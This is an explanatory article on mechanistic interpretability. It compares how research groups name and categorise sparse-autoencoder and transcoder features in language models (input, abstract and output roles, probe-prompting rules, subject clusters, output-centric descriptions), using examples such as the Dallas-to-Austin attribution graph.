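# Do Interpretability Groups Sort Model Features into Compatible Categories?

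## Features, labels and circuit diagrams

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, study the numbers inside a neural network and try to explain, in terms a person can follow, how it produces its outputs. Most recent work concerns large language models. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of artificial neurons, transforms the information at each position. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

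A model's activations are the numbers it computes at its intermediate stages. Readers can't interpret these numbers in raw form, so researchers break them into smaller elements called features. They give each feature a short name and sort the features into kinds, such as those that detect a word in the prompt and those that push the model towards a particular answer. Several research groups have their own sorting schemes, and they use the results to explain how a model reached an answer.

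### From neurons to features

Most single neurons, the natural first candidates for units of meaning, are polysemantic, which means that each becomes active on several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. According to *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a methods paper from the AI company Anthropic, a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many neurons. A researcher who looks at one neuron therefore sees fragments of many concepts.

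A common remedy is to train a second, simpler network that rewrites the activations in terms of a much larger set of elements, only a few of them active at any moment. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, a paper on an open-source software library, write its two steps, the encoder and the decoder, as

$$z = f(W_{enc}h + b_{enc})$$

$$\tilde{h}' = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

Here $h$ is the list of $d$ activations at one place in the model, for one token. Each row of the encoder matrix $W_{enc}$ is a direction in those activations, and multiplying by $h$ measures how far $h$ points along it. The vector $b_{enc}$ shifts the results, and the function $f$ removes the weak ones, for instance by setting every negative number to zero. The result is $z$, a list of $n$ numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each entry of $z$ is one feature, and its value is that feature's activation.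 There are many more features than activations in $h$, often 32 times as many or more. The decoder multiplies each active feature's column of $W_{dec}$ by that feature's activation and adds up the results to get $\tilde{h}'$, a prediction of some target activations $h'$. Training optimizes for accurate predictions and few active features, without anyone specifying in advance what any feature should stand for.

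A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild its input $h$ from a few features. A transcoder instead reads an MLP's input and predicts its output, so its features stand in for the MLP's computation, not just the model's state at one point. *Circuit Tracing* uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The dictionary of a sparse autoencoder or transcoder is the full set of features it has learned.

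Each feature in a dictionary has two directions. Its encoder row determines when the feature is active, and its decoder column determines what it then adds to the model's activations. The equations don't require the two directions to represent the same thing, which is one reason sorting features by what activates them can give different results from sorting them by their effects.

Dictionaries are also incomplete. The largest one that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was still 21.7 percent. Researchers also disagree about whether neurons are useful units of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse-autoencoder features, and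 they trace circuits directly in neurons. This makes little difference to sorting, because researchers must name and categorise the neurons in a circuit just as they would dictionary features.

### Reading and naming a feature

Researchers interpret a feature using two kinds of evidence. The first is the text that activates it. They run the dictionary over a large collection of texts, record how active the feature is on every token, and look at samples from the strongest activations down to the weakest. The strongest are usually the most informative. For example, Hanna and colleagues show a feature whose top examples all fall on the ends of plural noun subjects, which suggests an initial label. The second kind of evidence is a list of the output tokens whose scores the feature directly raises or lowers. Researchers compute it by multiplying the feature's decoder direction by the matrix that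 the model uses to turn its final activations into next-token scores. This list tends to be more informative for features in late layers, which are closer to the output.

The texts that activate a feature can suggest the opposite of its effect on the model's output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a late feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that typically activates just before the word "Austin" but makes "Austin" less likely. Someone who had only the texts would probably have labeled it as a feature that makes "Austin" more likely.

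Researchers can check how often such mistakes happen in arithmetic, because they can test a feature on every possible problem and see exactly what it does. When Ameisen and colleagues did this for sums of numbers from 0 to 99, they found many errors in the labels they had given from text examples alone. One feature responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They had labeled it as a feature for sums ending in 5, because a 5 came next in the texts. They had the feature's subject matter roughly right but were wrong about its place in the calculation. No complete table of problems exists for refusals or geography, so researchers can't expose such errors there in the same way.

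In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also criticize both kinds of evidence for what they call locality bias. Both describe a feature by what happens at the token where it is active, so they miss influences from much earlier in the text and effects much later. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain why a neuron became active in the first three layers, but not in later layers.

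A dictionary can contain millions of features, too many for people to label, so language models now do much of the naming. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) follow a typical procedure in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. They give GPT-5 mini five texts on which the feature is active, together with the tokens it most promotes and most suppresses, and ask for a short description. A common way to grade a label is to give it to a second model that has not seen the feature's activations. The second model uses the label and the bare texts to predict how active the feature will be on each token, and the label's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. A high score means that the label predicts activity well on those texts, but not necessarily that it captures what the feature does in the model. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automated labels but generally found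 human ones more reliable, and Hanna and colleagues consider how best to evaluate labels an open question.

"Texas", "plural nouns" and "say Austin" are labels. A category is the kind of thing a feature is, such as a detector of an input token, a promoter of an output or a carrier of an abstract concept. Most people would put features labeled "Texas" and "California" in the same category. Two annotators may also give a feature the same label but mean different categories. Both may write "Texas", one meaning that the feature responds to the word "Texas" in the prompt and the other that it represents the state however the text refers to it. You couldn't see this disagreement from a list of labels alone.

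### From a prompt to a diagram

Categories start to matter for explanations when researchers assemble features into a circuit. The standard demonstration uses the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which should be completed with "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. Lindsey and colleagues wanted to know whether Claude 3.5 Haiku takes both steps internally or has memorised the sentence.

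They first ran the prompt and recorded which features were active at which token. Each feature at each position becomes a node in an attribution graph, a diagram of what influenced what on that one prompt. The prompt's tokens and the candidate outputs are nodes too, as are "error nodes" for whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. The arrow from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

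where $a_s$ is the activation of the source on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is how strongly the target's input responds to it. To make this simple product exact, the method holds the model's attention patterns fixed. The graph can therefore show what information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but not why attention fetched it.

Even for a short prompt, the graph can have millions of arrows, so the next step is to prune it. An algorithm adds up the strength of all direct and indirect paths from each node to the output, then keeps enough of the most influential nodes to account for roughly 80 percent of the total. Ameisen and colleagues report that this cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of arrows about five-hundredfold. They chose the cut-off by hand and call it arbitrary. Patel and colleagues used a stricter cut-off to reduce the Dallas graph for Gemma-2-2B,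 a small open model from Google, to 42 features.

A person then reads the surviving features as described above and groups those that seem to do the same job into a supernode, which the final diagram shows as a single box. For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues formed supernodes such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". "Dallas" feeds "Texas", "capital" feeds "say a capital", and both "Texas" and "say a capital" feed "say Austin". A weaker path runs directly from "Dallas" to the answer, so the two-step reasoning exists alongside something closer to memory.

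To test the diagram, they forced the activations of a whole supernode to new values. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" mostly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland made the model answer "Sacramento". Hanna and colleagues repeated the swap on Gemma-2-2B. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.44 to 0.09, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer, at 0.30.

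This is good evidence that something in both models stands for the state and that the answer depends on it. It is weaker evidence for the exact grouping of features, because an intervention on a supernode changes all its members together and would have much the same effect if one or two of them belonged elsewhere. Lindsey and colleagues settled their labels and groupings before they measured the effects, which guards against adjusting them to fit the results. They report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the Dallas prompt is one of those successes. Each graph also covers only a single prompt. *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a joint review by five organisations, likens such graphs to "execution traces", which record one run rather than the general algorithm.

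### The grouping step

Ameisen and colleagues group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar outputs, or have similar arrows in and out, depending on the claim they want to make about the mechanism. In a prompt about an invented organisation with "Digital" in its name, three features respond to different forms of that word. They go into one box because only the initial D matters for the acronym the model has to produce. A box about Michael Jordan includes a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on his name. On the Dallas prompt, one of the Texas features concerns law and government in Texas, which Ameisen and colleagues ignore when they group it. They call the process "inherently somewhat subjective". They did not measure how coherent their supernodes are and left readers to judge.

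The work is also slow, with Patel and colleagues estimating one to two researcher-hours to annotate one graph fully. They take the figure from Lindsey and colleagues, who wrote more loosely that a trained person can see the key mechanisms within ten minutes and usually has a clear overall picture after one to two hours, but that validation may take longer. Several teams have therefore tried to automate the grouping, including Birardi and Paulo (2025) in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), however, still relied on human experts to derive the final circuit.

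Grouping features requires categories, even if nobody writes them down. Separating "capital" from "say a capital" presupposes a distinction between features that respond to a word and features that promote an answer. Patel and colleagues include this distinction in their instructions, which allow only output features in an output supernode. The annotators of the Gemma-2-2B graph that Hanna and colleagues published made the distinction less sharply. One of their five supernodes is named "capital cities / say a capital city", which combines a concept and an output. Another is named "preposition followed by place name". One Texas feature is active both at "Dallas" and at the following "is", and they put the first occurrence in the "Texas" supernode and left the second ungrouped. The *ADAG* paper by Arora and colleagues lists eight groups for prompts of this type on Llama 3.1 8B, including "location"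 and "say a location".

These differences do not show that the groups disagree, because the researchers studied different models and sorted different units. Holding the model fixed does not remove the problem. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces the Dallas prompt through Gemma-2-2B with another method, and its automated labels for two signals from the same "Dallas" token are "names of major cities beginning with 'D'" and "references to Dallas, Texas, or its associated entities". The first label is closer to a spelling pattern and the second to a concept. A better test of whether groups disagree would be to give a second group the same pruned graph, with the same features and the same evidence about each, and compare its diagram with the original.

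## The classification schemes in use

A second group working on the same pruned graph would first have to decide which kinds of feature to look for. Published schemes sort features either by function, meaning what activates a feature or what it changes in the model's later computation, or by subject matter, such as mathematics, safety or program code. Function and subject matter are independent of each other. The features "Austin" and "say Austin" share a subject but differ in function. Features that respond to the words "Texas" and "derivative" have the same kind of function but different subjects. Two groups can therefore sort the same features into very different categories without contradicting each other.

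### Input, abstract and output features

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* presents Anthropic's scheme in one short paragraph, in a list of structures that Lindsey and colleagues often saw in attribution graphs. Most graphs start with input features, which represent tokens or other simple properties of the prompt, and end with output features, which are easiest to understand by the tokens they make more or less likely. More abstract features, which represent higher-level concepts or computations, usually lie between the two. The paper connects this to an older picture from Elhage and colleagues, in which a model's early layers assemble tokens into concepts and its late layers turn concepts back into tokens.

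This summarizes what the team observed, whereas Ameisen and colleagues come closer to giving instructions for sorting features. They define an input feature as one that activates on a single token or a few closely related tokens, and an output feature as one that promotes a single token or a few closely related tokens. They find both easy to label. They describe the remaining features only as more abstract and harder to label, and for these they also look at which other features each one connects to. "Abstract" is therefore partly a catch-all category. A feature can end up in it because it represents a concept or because nobody has found a simple explanation for it.

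The wording also differs slightly between the two papers. Lindsey and colleagues count features that suppress tokens as output features, while Ameisen and colleagues mention only promotion. The late feature that makes "Austin" less likely fits the broader definition but does not clearly fit the narrower one.

For arithmetic, Ameisen and colleagues use more specific categories. "Add X" features respond to one of the two numbers, "sum" features represent a property of the result, and "lookup table" features come between them. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 is a lookup-table feature. There is a mathematical reason why the model needs such a step. Suppose a feature receives only separate information about two numbers, $x$ and $y$. Its input before any threshold, $g$, is then a part that depends on $x$, plus a part that depends on $y$, plus a constant. It follows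 that for any four numbers

$$g(x, y) + g(z, w) = g(x, w) + g(z, y)$$

If both terms on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be positive too. A feature for "the sum is 5" that is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. So the model can't compute a general sum feature from the two numbers in one step. At least in arithmetic, some of the features in the middle do a specific part of the computation, and "abstract" is not just a label for features researchers have failed to understand.

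### Birardi and Paulo's four roles

Birardi and Paulo's pipeline, probe prompting, replaces a reader's judgement with explicit rules. In *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi (2025) argued that reading graphs by hand leads different researchers to inconsistent taxonomies, but did not measure the inconsistency. The revised version of June 2026 has four categories, which Birardi and Paulo present as extending the roles in Anthropic's case studies. They apply the categories to a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma-2-2B, on prompts about US states, books, products and paintings.

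The method compares how each feature behaves on several short texts. It starts from an attribution graph and keeps the most influential features, usually 200 to 700 of them. A separate language model receives the original prompt and a list of concepts to expect, then writes four or five probe prompts that resemble the original in form but vary in content. For "The company that makes the iPhone was founded by", the probes include "A famous product is the iPhone" and "The founder of Apple is Steve Jobs". The method then measures every feature's activation on every token of every probe.

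Birardi and Paulo divide tokens into function words, a fixed list of 87 such as "is", "the" and "of", and content words, which are all the rest. The token on which a feature is most active in a probe is its peak token. The rules rely mainly on these measurements:

- Peak consistency is the share of probes in which the feature has its most common peak token.
- The number of distinct peaks is how many different peak tokens the feature has across the probes on which it is active.
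- The function-word margin is the feature's highest activation on a function word minus its highest activation on a content word, as a percentage of its highest activation anywhere.
- Sparsity is $(\text{peak} - \text{mean})/\text{peak}$ for one probe, and the rules use the median over the active probes.

Each feature goes through the following rules in order, and the first one that fits decides its category:

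1. Semantic-Dictionary: peak consistency is at least 80 percent, and there is only one distinct peak.
2. Say-X: the function-word margin is at least 50 percent, the confidence that the peaks fall on function words is at least 0.90, and the feature is in layer 7 or later.
3. Relationship: median sparsity is below 0.45.
4. Semantic-Concept: the feature is in layer 3 or earlier, or at least half of its peaks are on content words, or its function-word margin is below 50 percent.
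5. Review: everything else. Birardi and Paulo exclude these features from further analysis.

The order of the rules affects how a feature is classified. As printed, the Semantic-Dictionary rule does not exclude function words, so a feature that peaked on "is" in every probe would count as a detector of the word "is" before anyone tested it for Say-X, even if it promoted an answer. The 2025 version had no strict order. A feature that met several rules went to the category with the highest weighted score. Peak consistency made up 40 percent of the weight, confidence in the category 30, layer 20 and sparsity 10. Some features may have changed category between the versions even though the evidence had not changed.

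Say-X features are supposed to promote an output, but Birardi and Paulo infer this role from where a feature is active, without measuring what it promotes. In their example, a layer-11 feature peaks on "by" in a prompt about the founder of the company that makes Oracle Database, and on "is" in several probes. To name such a feature, the pipeline searches up to seven tokens away for a content word, forwards from "is" and backwards from "of", which here produces "Say (founder)". Ameisen and colleagues use "say X" for features that they have seen promote a token. The two definitions will often pick out the same features, because a model tends to compute its answer on the word just before it. But a feature that activates before "Austin" and suppresses it could pass Birardi and Paulo's test without meeting Ameisen and colleagues' definition.

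The layer condition is also looser than the observation used to justify it. Birardi and Paulo explain that they observed Say-X behaviour only in the later half of the network, but the cut-off, layer 7 of 26, is only about a quarter of the way through. In the 2025 version, Birardi reports an average layer of 16.4 for Say-X features and takes this as evidence that late layers specialise in output. The rule guarantees part of that result by excluding the first seven layers, but it probably doesn't explain all of it, since 16.4 is well above the cut-off.

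The Relationship rule picks out features that are active on most of a text, with sparsity below 0.45, meaning that the average activation is more than 55 percent of the peak. On the probe "A major city in Delaware, USA is Wilmington", the example feature has a peak of 41.3 and an average of about 31, which gives a sparsity of 0.24. Its highest activations on this probe and the others include "capital", "state", "Delaware" and "Wilmington", so it plausibly relates to states and their capitals. But the rule only measures how evenly the activation is spread, and a feature for the general topic of US geography might look the same.

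Semantic-Concept is meant for features that respond to several words with a common meaning, such as a layer-4 feature that is active on "Edward", "Hopper" and "Nighthawks", the title of one of Edward Hopper's paintings. Its conditions are much broader than this, because a feature needs to meet only one of them. A feature goes to Review, the leftover class, only if it peaks mainly on function words, lies above layer 3, and fails Say-X because it is in layers 4 to 6 or because its peaks are not consistent enough. Review therefore covers only a narrow set of features that nearly qualify as Say-X, and a feature with no discernible meaning can easily be classified as Semantic-Concept instead.

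In the early layers, when a feature qualifies for Semantic-Concept only because of its layer, Birardi and Paulo relabel it as a "fallback" Semantic-Dictionary feature and report it together with the features that met the Semantic-Dictionary rule. One fallback feature, in layer 3, responds to "Island" in "Rhode Island" but also to "is" and "serving". The published Semantic-Dictionary totals therefore include features that failed the rule for that category.

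Birardi and Paulo adjusted the thresholds by hand on a few pilot circuits and then froze them. Moving any of the four main thresholds by 10 percent changed the category of at most 1.5 percent of about 8,000 features, so the exact values matter little. The word list matters more, since the English pipeline produced incoherent results on the French prompt "le contraire de 'petit' est" until they added French function words.

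The pipeline is meant to build supernodes automatically by grouping features that have the same role and the same name. A feature stays ungrouped if its role or name holds in fewer than 60 percent of the probes. Birardi compared the 2025 version's groups with groups made by clustering features on geometric similarity. Features in the rule-based groups had more consistent peak tokens (0.425 against 0.183) and more similar activation patterns (0.762 against 0.130). This is a weak test because the rules sort features partly by their peak tokens.

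A feature's role is also specific to a particular family of prompts. Birardi and Paulo require only that a feature behave consistently on the probes they use, and accept that it may respond to unrelated things elsewhere. A different set of probes could therefore give the same feature a different role. Lindsey and colleagues make a milder version of this point about features with several facets. In their view, the meaning of the Texas law and government feature can stay constant while the part of it that matters changes from prompt to prompt.

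### Other ways to sort by function

An informal proposal from May 2026 keeps the input and output categories but splits the abstract one into "cross" and "obscure" features. It compares the words around a feature's peak in its strongest example texts. A feature counts as input if the words up to the peak are similar across texts, and as output if the words after the peak are similar. A cross feature shows a pattern only when the words on both sides are taken together. An obscure feature shows no pattern, and a person has to examine it. The aim is to save money by labeling the easy features with cheap methods. Its author had not tested the scheme, and like the Say-X rule, it judges output features by the text where they are active. Unlike Anthropic's scheme, it separates features that stand for something abstract from features that nobody understands.

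Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, categorized features because they wanted to show that their sparse autoencoder, which draws on several layers at once, produced features that were easier to interpret than those of rival designs. They gave GPT-4o the tokens that activate a feature, with their contexts and activation values, and asked it to choose between three categories. Low-level features distinguish the senses of a word, high-level features respond to patterns across a longer piece of text, and undiscernible features reflect noise or irrelevant patterns. GPT-4o also scored each feature from 1 to 5 for how consistently its examples fit one pattern. Shi and colleagues took the distinction between low and high level from Yun and colleagues (2021), who found low-level features mainly in early layers and high-level ones in deeper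 layers.

Shi and colleagues use "high-level" differently from how Anthropic uses "abstract". Their high-level examples are sentence patterns such as "more X than Y" and "do everything possible". They class a feature for the Olympics as low-level, and their instructions to GPT-4o include "Europe" as a low-level example. By that standard a "Texas" feature would probably be low-level too, although it is the intermediate concept in the Dallas graph. Their scheme also has no category for output-promoting features. GPT-4o isn't shown the promoted tokens, so it would have to judge a "say Austin" feature by the words that come before "Austin".

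*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) sorts features by whether they do more to analyse the input or to affect the output, and uses this to choose which ones to adjust when steering a model's behaviour. Turning up a feature that only recognises a topic may do little to change that behaviour. The categories differ by degree, so a feature can do some of both.

Liu and Deng (2026) object in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that the usual methods assume every feature has a meaning. They classify features from the model's weights, without example texts, and check their claims by removing selected features. They too distinguish input-oriented from output-oriented features, in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. The relation between a feature's meaning and its role in attention runs in opposite directions for the two groups. This is some evidence that the distinction reflects how the model works, not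 just how people read example texts.

Liu and Deng also find that the distribution of features across layers depends on the model's design. In models that use the same matrix to turn tokens into activations and final activations into token scores, semantic features follow a U-shaped curve across the layers. In models with two separate matrices, the pattern splits. A fixed layer cut-off such as the one for Say-X may therefore work for Gemma-2-2B but not for other models.

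### Sorting by subject matter

Researchers who study how training changes a model tend to sort features by subject, because they want to know which abilities the training affected. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary language model with a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. They trained a transcoder on the difference between the two models' MLPs, so each feature represents a part of what the reasoning training changed. GPT-5-mini then sorted the features, using up to ten texts that strongly activate each feature and the tokens that feature most promotes.

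GPT-5-mini classified about 48 percent of the features as "language", which covers punctuation, grammar and common words. Another 37 percent were "domain" features, for technical content in mathematics, science and code, 9 percent were "reasoning" features, and the remaining 6 percent or so were "uninterpretable". In the examples given in its instructions, "therefore" is language, "derivative" is domain, and "wait" is reasoning when it marks the hesitation typical of reasoning models. Every example text came from a reasoning transcript, so Hu and colleagues told GPT-5-mini not to count a feature as reasoning just because it appeared in one.

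These categories mix features with different functions. The language class includes both features that activate on punctuation and features that promote common words, which would be at opposite ends of a graph in Anthropic's scheme. Hu and colleagues do sort by function, but only within the reasoning class. "Output" features promote tokens such as "Wait". "Simple input" features respond to particular words in any context. "Abstract input" features depend on context, for instance by responding to "doesn't" only where the reasoning has reached a contradiction. The subject categories aren't arbitrary, however. When Hu and colleagues removed the reasoning features, the most affected tokens included "Wait" and "Hmm", whereas removing domain features mostly affected digits and mathematical symbols.

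Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, used seven categories to study fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a desired behaviour. The model was Gemma 3 1B, and the four training tasks were logical inference, mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. Chopra identified the features that each kind of training disturbed most and looked up existing descriptions of them on Neuronpedia, a public website for model features. GPT-5.4-mini then assigned each description to exactly one category:

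- Persona: greetings, apologies and other conversational phrases
- Structure: bullet points, list separators and data formats
- Code: programming syntax and technical documentation
- Reasoning: words such as "because", and mathematical steps
- Safety: refusals, legal disclaimers and harmful content
- Multilingual: words and scripts from languages other than English
- Collateral: trivia, specific people and places, and anything else unrelated to an assistant's abilities

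Chopra calls these "functional clusters", but all except Collateral are topics. A feature that recognises a refusal and one that promotes the first word of a refusal would both go under Safety. GPT-5.4-mini also received feature descriptions without the activating texts or promoted tokens, so any mistake in a description carries over into the category.

Unlike the other leftover classes, Collateral holds features that may be perfectly clear but don't seem relevant to the purpose of the training. "Texas", a feature for a specific place, would probably go there, even though the Dallas explanation depends on it. For the tool-calling task in layer 22, Collateral's share of the disturbed features fell as the dictionary grew, from 42.5 percent with about 16,000 features to 26 percent with 65,000 and 12 percent with 262,000. Chopra suggests that larger dictionaries separate concepts more cleanly.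 The trend did not hold for every task or layer, and the percentages come from only 10 to 50 features each. One of the study's main findings, that training on logical inference disturbs Code features more than any other kind in layer 22, is based on four features out of ten.

### Differences in evidence and rules

These differences limit what comparing totals can show. If the leftover class is 6 percent in one study and 12 percent in another, the first dictionary is not necessarily easier to interpret, because one class may hold features with no clear pattern and the other may hold features with no obvious use. Exclusive categories cause a related problem, because many features have both a recognisable trigger and a recognisable effect, and the annotator has to decide which is more important. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this in their instructions, which allow an output feature to have an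 input pattern as long as its effect on the output is "the main story". Ameisen and colleagues give no rule for such cases.

The table compares the schemes on four questions, counting activating texts as input evidence and promoted or suppressed tokens as output evidence.

| Scheme | Input or output evidence? | Fixed, or relative to a prompt? | Exclusive categories? | Leftover class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
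| Input, abstract, output (Lindsey and colleagues; Ameisen and colleagues) | Both, plus connections in the graph | Meaning mostly fixed; role in a supernode relative to the prompt | No stated rule | None by name, but "abstract" partly serves as one |
| Semantic-Dictionary, Say-X, Relationship, Semantic-Concept (Birardi and Paulo) | Input, plus the feature's layer | Relative to a set of probe prompts | Yes, the first matching rule decides | Review: matches no rule |
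| Low-level, high-level, undiscernible (Shi and colleagues) | Input | Fixed | Yes | Undiscernible: noise or irrelevant patterns |
| Language, domain, reasoning, uninterpretable (Hu and colleagues) | Both | Fixed | Yes, with a second category for reasoning features | Uninterpretable: no clear pattern |
| Seven subject clusters (Chopra) | Neither directly; existing written descriptions | Fixed | Yes | Collateral: unrelated to an assistant's abilities |

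## Input-token features and output-promoting features

In a dictionary, input evidence and output evidence describe different parts of a feature, so a feature that fits an input category may fit an output category equally well.

### Two sides of every feature

Each feature $i$ has an encoder row $e_i$, which determines its activation $z_i$, and a decoder column $d_i$, which determines what the feature adds to the model's activations. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats the encoder and decoder as the detecting and generating halves of a sparse autoencoder. In Ameisen and colleagues' definitions, restated in this notation, an input-token feature has a high $z_i$ only on one token or a few closely related ones, and an output-promoting feature makes one token, or a few closely related ones, more likely to come next when $z_i$ rises. The first definition depends on $e_i$, while the second depends on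 $d_i$ and on what later layers do with it. A feature can therefore meet both definitions, only one, or neither.

An input-token feature also has effects, since pruning would otherwise remove it from an attribution graph. The "Dallas" features matter in the Dallas graph because they activate the "Texas" features, and something must also activate the "say Austin" features. The "Dallas" example also shows that a feature's effect is broader than the list of tokens it promotes, because much of it may pass through other features first.

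Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, describe a feature that seems to meet both definitions. The feature, from layer 29 of Llama 3.1 8B, is active on the token "coff", including in "coffin". When they suppressed it on a prompt about a funeral, the model wrote words like "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature therefore responds to "coff" and also affects whether the model writes it. A language model that saw only activating texts had labeled the feature "references to coffee", which mentions only one of the words that contain "coff".

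### A detector of "is" or "say capital"?

Feature 20-clt-hp:74108, from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, is a harder case. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, use it to explain why they compare several prompts. On "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", its only visible activation is 3.6, on "is". Someone who saw just this prompt could reasonably take it for a detector of the word "is". The five probe prompts give a different picture:

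| Probe prompt | Visible activations |
|---|---|
| A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas | None |
| The capital city of Texas is Austin | "is" 26.3 |
| A state in the United States is Texas | None |
| The primary city serving as the seat of government for a state is the capital city | "as" 17.0, "the" before "seat" 20.9, "is" 29.9, "the" before "capital" 62.9 |
| The state in which a city is located is the state containing | None |

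Birardi and Paulo conclude that the feature peaks on whatever function word precedes "capital", and they read it as a "say capital" feature. Its highest activation is on the "the" directly before "capital". It is visibly active on only two of the six occurrences of "is" in these probes, so it can't be a simple detector of "is".

Their description doesn't fit every activation. In the second probe, the active "is" comes before "Austin", and in the fourth, two of the activations come before "seat of government". A feature that is active whenever the next words name or describe a capital would fit all of these, as well as the original prompt, where the next word should be "Austin". If so, the feature is closer to the "say a capital" group in Anthropic's Dallas diagram than to a feature that promotes the word "capital".

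The feature counts as output-promoting either way. As with every Say-X feature, though, the evidence shows only where it is active. Checking which tokens its decoder direction promotes would help decide between the two readings. The classification also depends heavily on the fourth probe, because without it every visible activation would fall on "is" and the rules might have classed the feature as a single-token detector.

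### Descriptions written from the output side

If the two sides of a feature often differ, a description written from one side should do worse at predicting the other. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested this on about 12,000 features and neurons from Gemma-2 2B, GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They compared descriptions based on three kinds of evidence:

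- MaxAct uses the texts that most strongly activate the feature.
- VocabProj uses the 50 tokens that the feature's direction most promotes and the 50 it most suppresses, calculated directly from the weights.
- TokenChange uses the tokens whose scores change most when researchers force the feature to a high value on 32 random snippets of text.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then tested each description in two ways. For the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five produced the higher average activation. For the output test, they forced the feature to four increasing strengths while the model under study continued three open-ended prompts, such as "I think". They did the same with two random features. GPT-4o mini then had to pick which of the three sets of continuations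 matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

The text-based descriptions (MaxAct) generally did better on the input test, and the output-based ones (VocabProj and TokenChange) on the output test. For neurons in the instruction-tuned Llama, MaxAct passed the input test 85.6 percent of the time, compared with 71.2 percent for VocabProj and 74 percent for TokenChange. For Gemma-2 features from the residual stream (the running total of activations passed from layer to layer), VocabProj passed the output test 56.5 percent of the time and TokenChange 54.9 percent, compared with 49.2 percent for MaxAct. Combining the two kinds of evidence raised Gemma-2's scores on both tests by 6 to 10 points over the best single method.

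The gap on the output test is modest, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues call that test fairly noisy. But the improvement from combining methods is hard to explain unless each kind of evidence contains information the other lacks. On the output test, the best methods reached about 66 percent for residual-stream features but only 45 to 50 percent for features of MLP outputs. Transcoders, which researchers use for most attribution graphs, also predict MLP outputs, so the output side of their features may be similarly hard to describe.

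Looking only at a feature's inputs or only at its outputs can miss what it represents. In one of their examples, a feature is active mainly on text about competition in business and finance, and increasing its activation makes the model write about war. Together, these observations suggest a feature for expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither "business competition" nor "war" labels well on its own.

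To see how common such cases are, Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared by hand the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 Gemma-2 features, using descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41 percent of the features. For another 23 percent, they covered different aspects that made sense together, as in the war example. For a further 23 percent, the output description was a broader version of the input one. The remaining 13 percent had no clear relation, though some of these may reflect vague descriptions more than strange features. In the published example, the input description is "mentions of notable locations, organizations, or events", which could apply to much news text.

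A feature's effects on output can help researchers find inputs that activate it. Neuronpedia lists some features as dead because no text in its collection activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 of these from Gemma-2 2B and built prompts from the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses, along with sentences based on its output descriptions. The prompts activated 62 percent of the residual-stream features and 9.1 percent of the MLP features. In 423 cases, a single token after the beginning-of-text marker was enough. A scheme that relies on activating texts from a fixed collection would have had no evidence for categorising any of the 1,850 features, although many had a simple trigger.

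### Scoring the two sides

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov give each feature a score for each side. They start with $\ell$, the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder direction most promotes. They also collect $T$, the tokens on which the feature is most active in up to 100 sentences. The input score is the share of $T$ that also appears in $\ell$:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

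For the output score, they force the feature to a very high value while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience,". They find the token from $\ell$ that comes highest in the model's predictions and calculate

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where $p$ is that token's probability, $r$ is its rank and $|V|$ is the size of the model's vocabulary. The output score is the value of $P$ with the feature forced up minus the value without the intervention. A high score means that the feature really does promote at least one of the tokens that its weights suggest.

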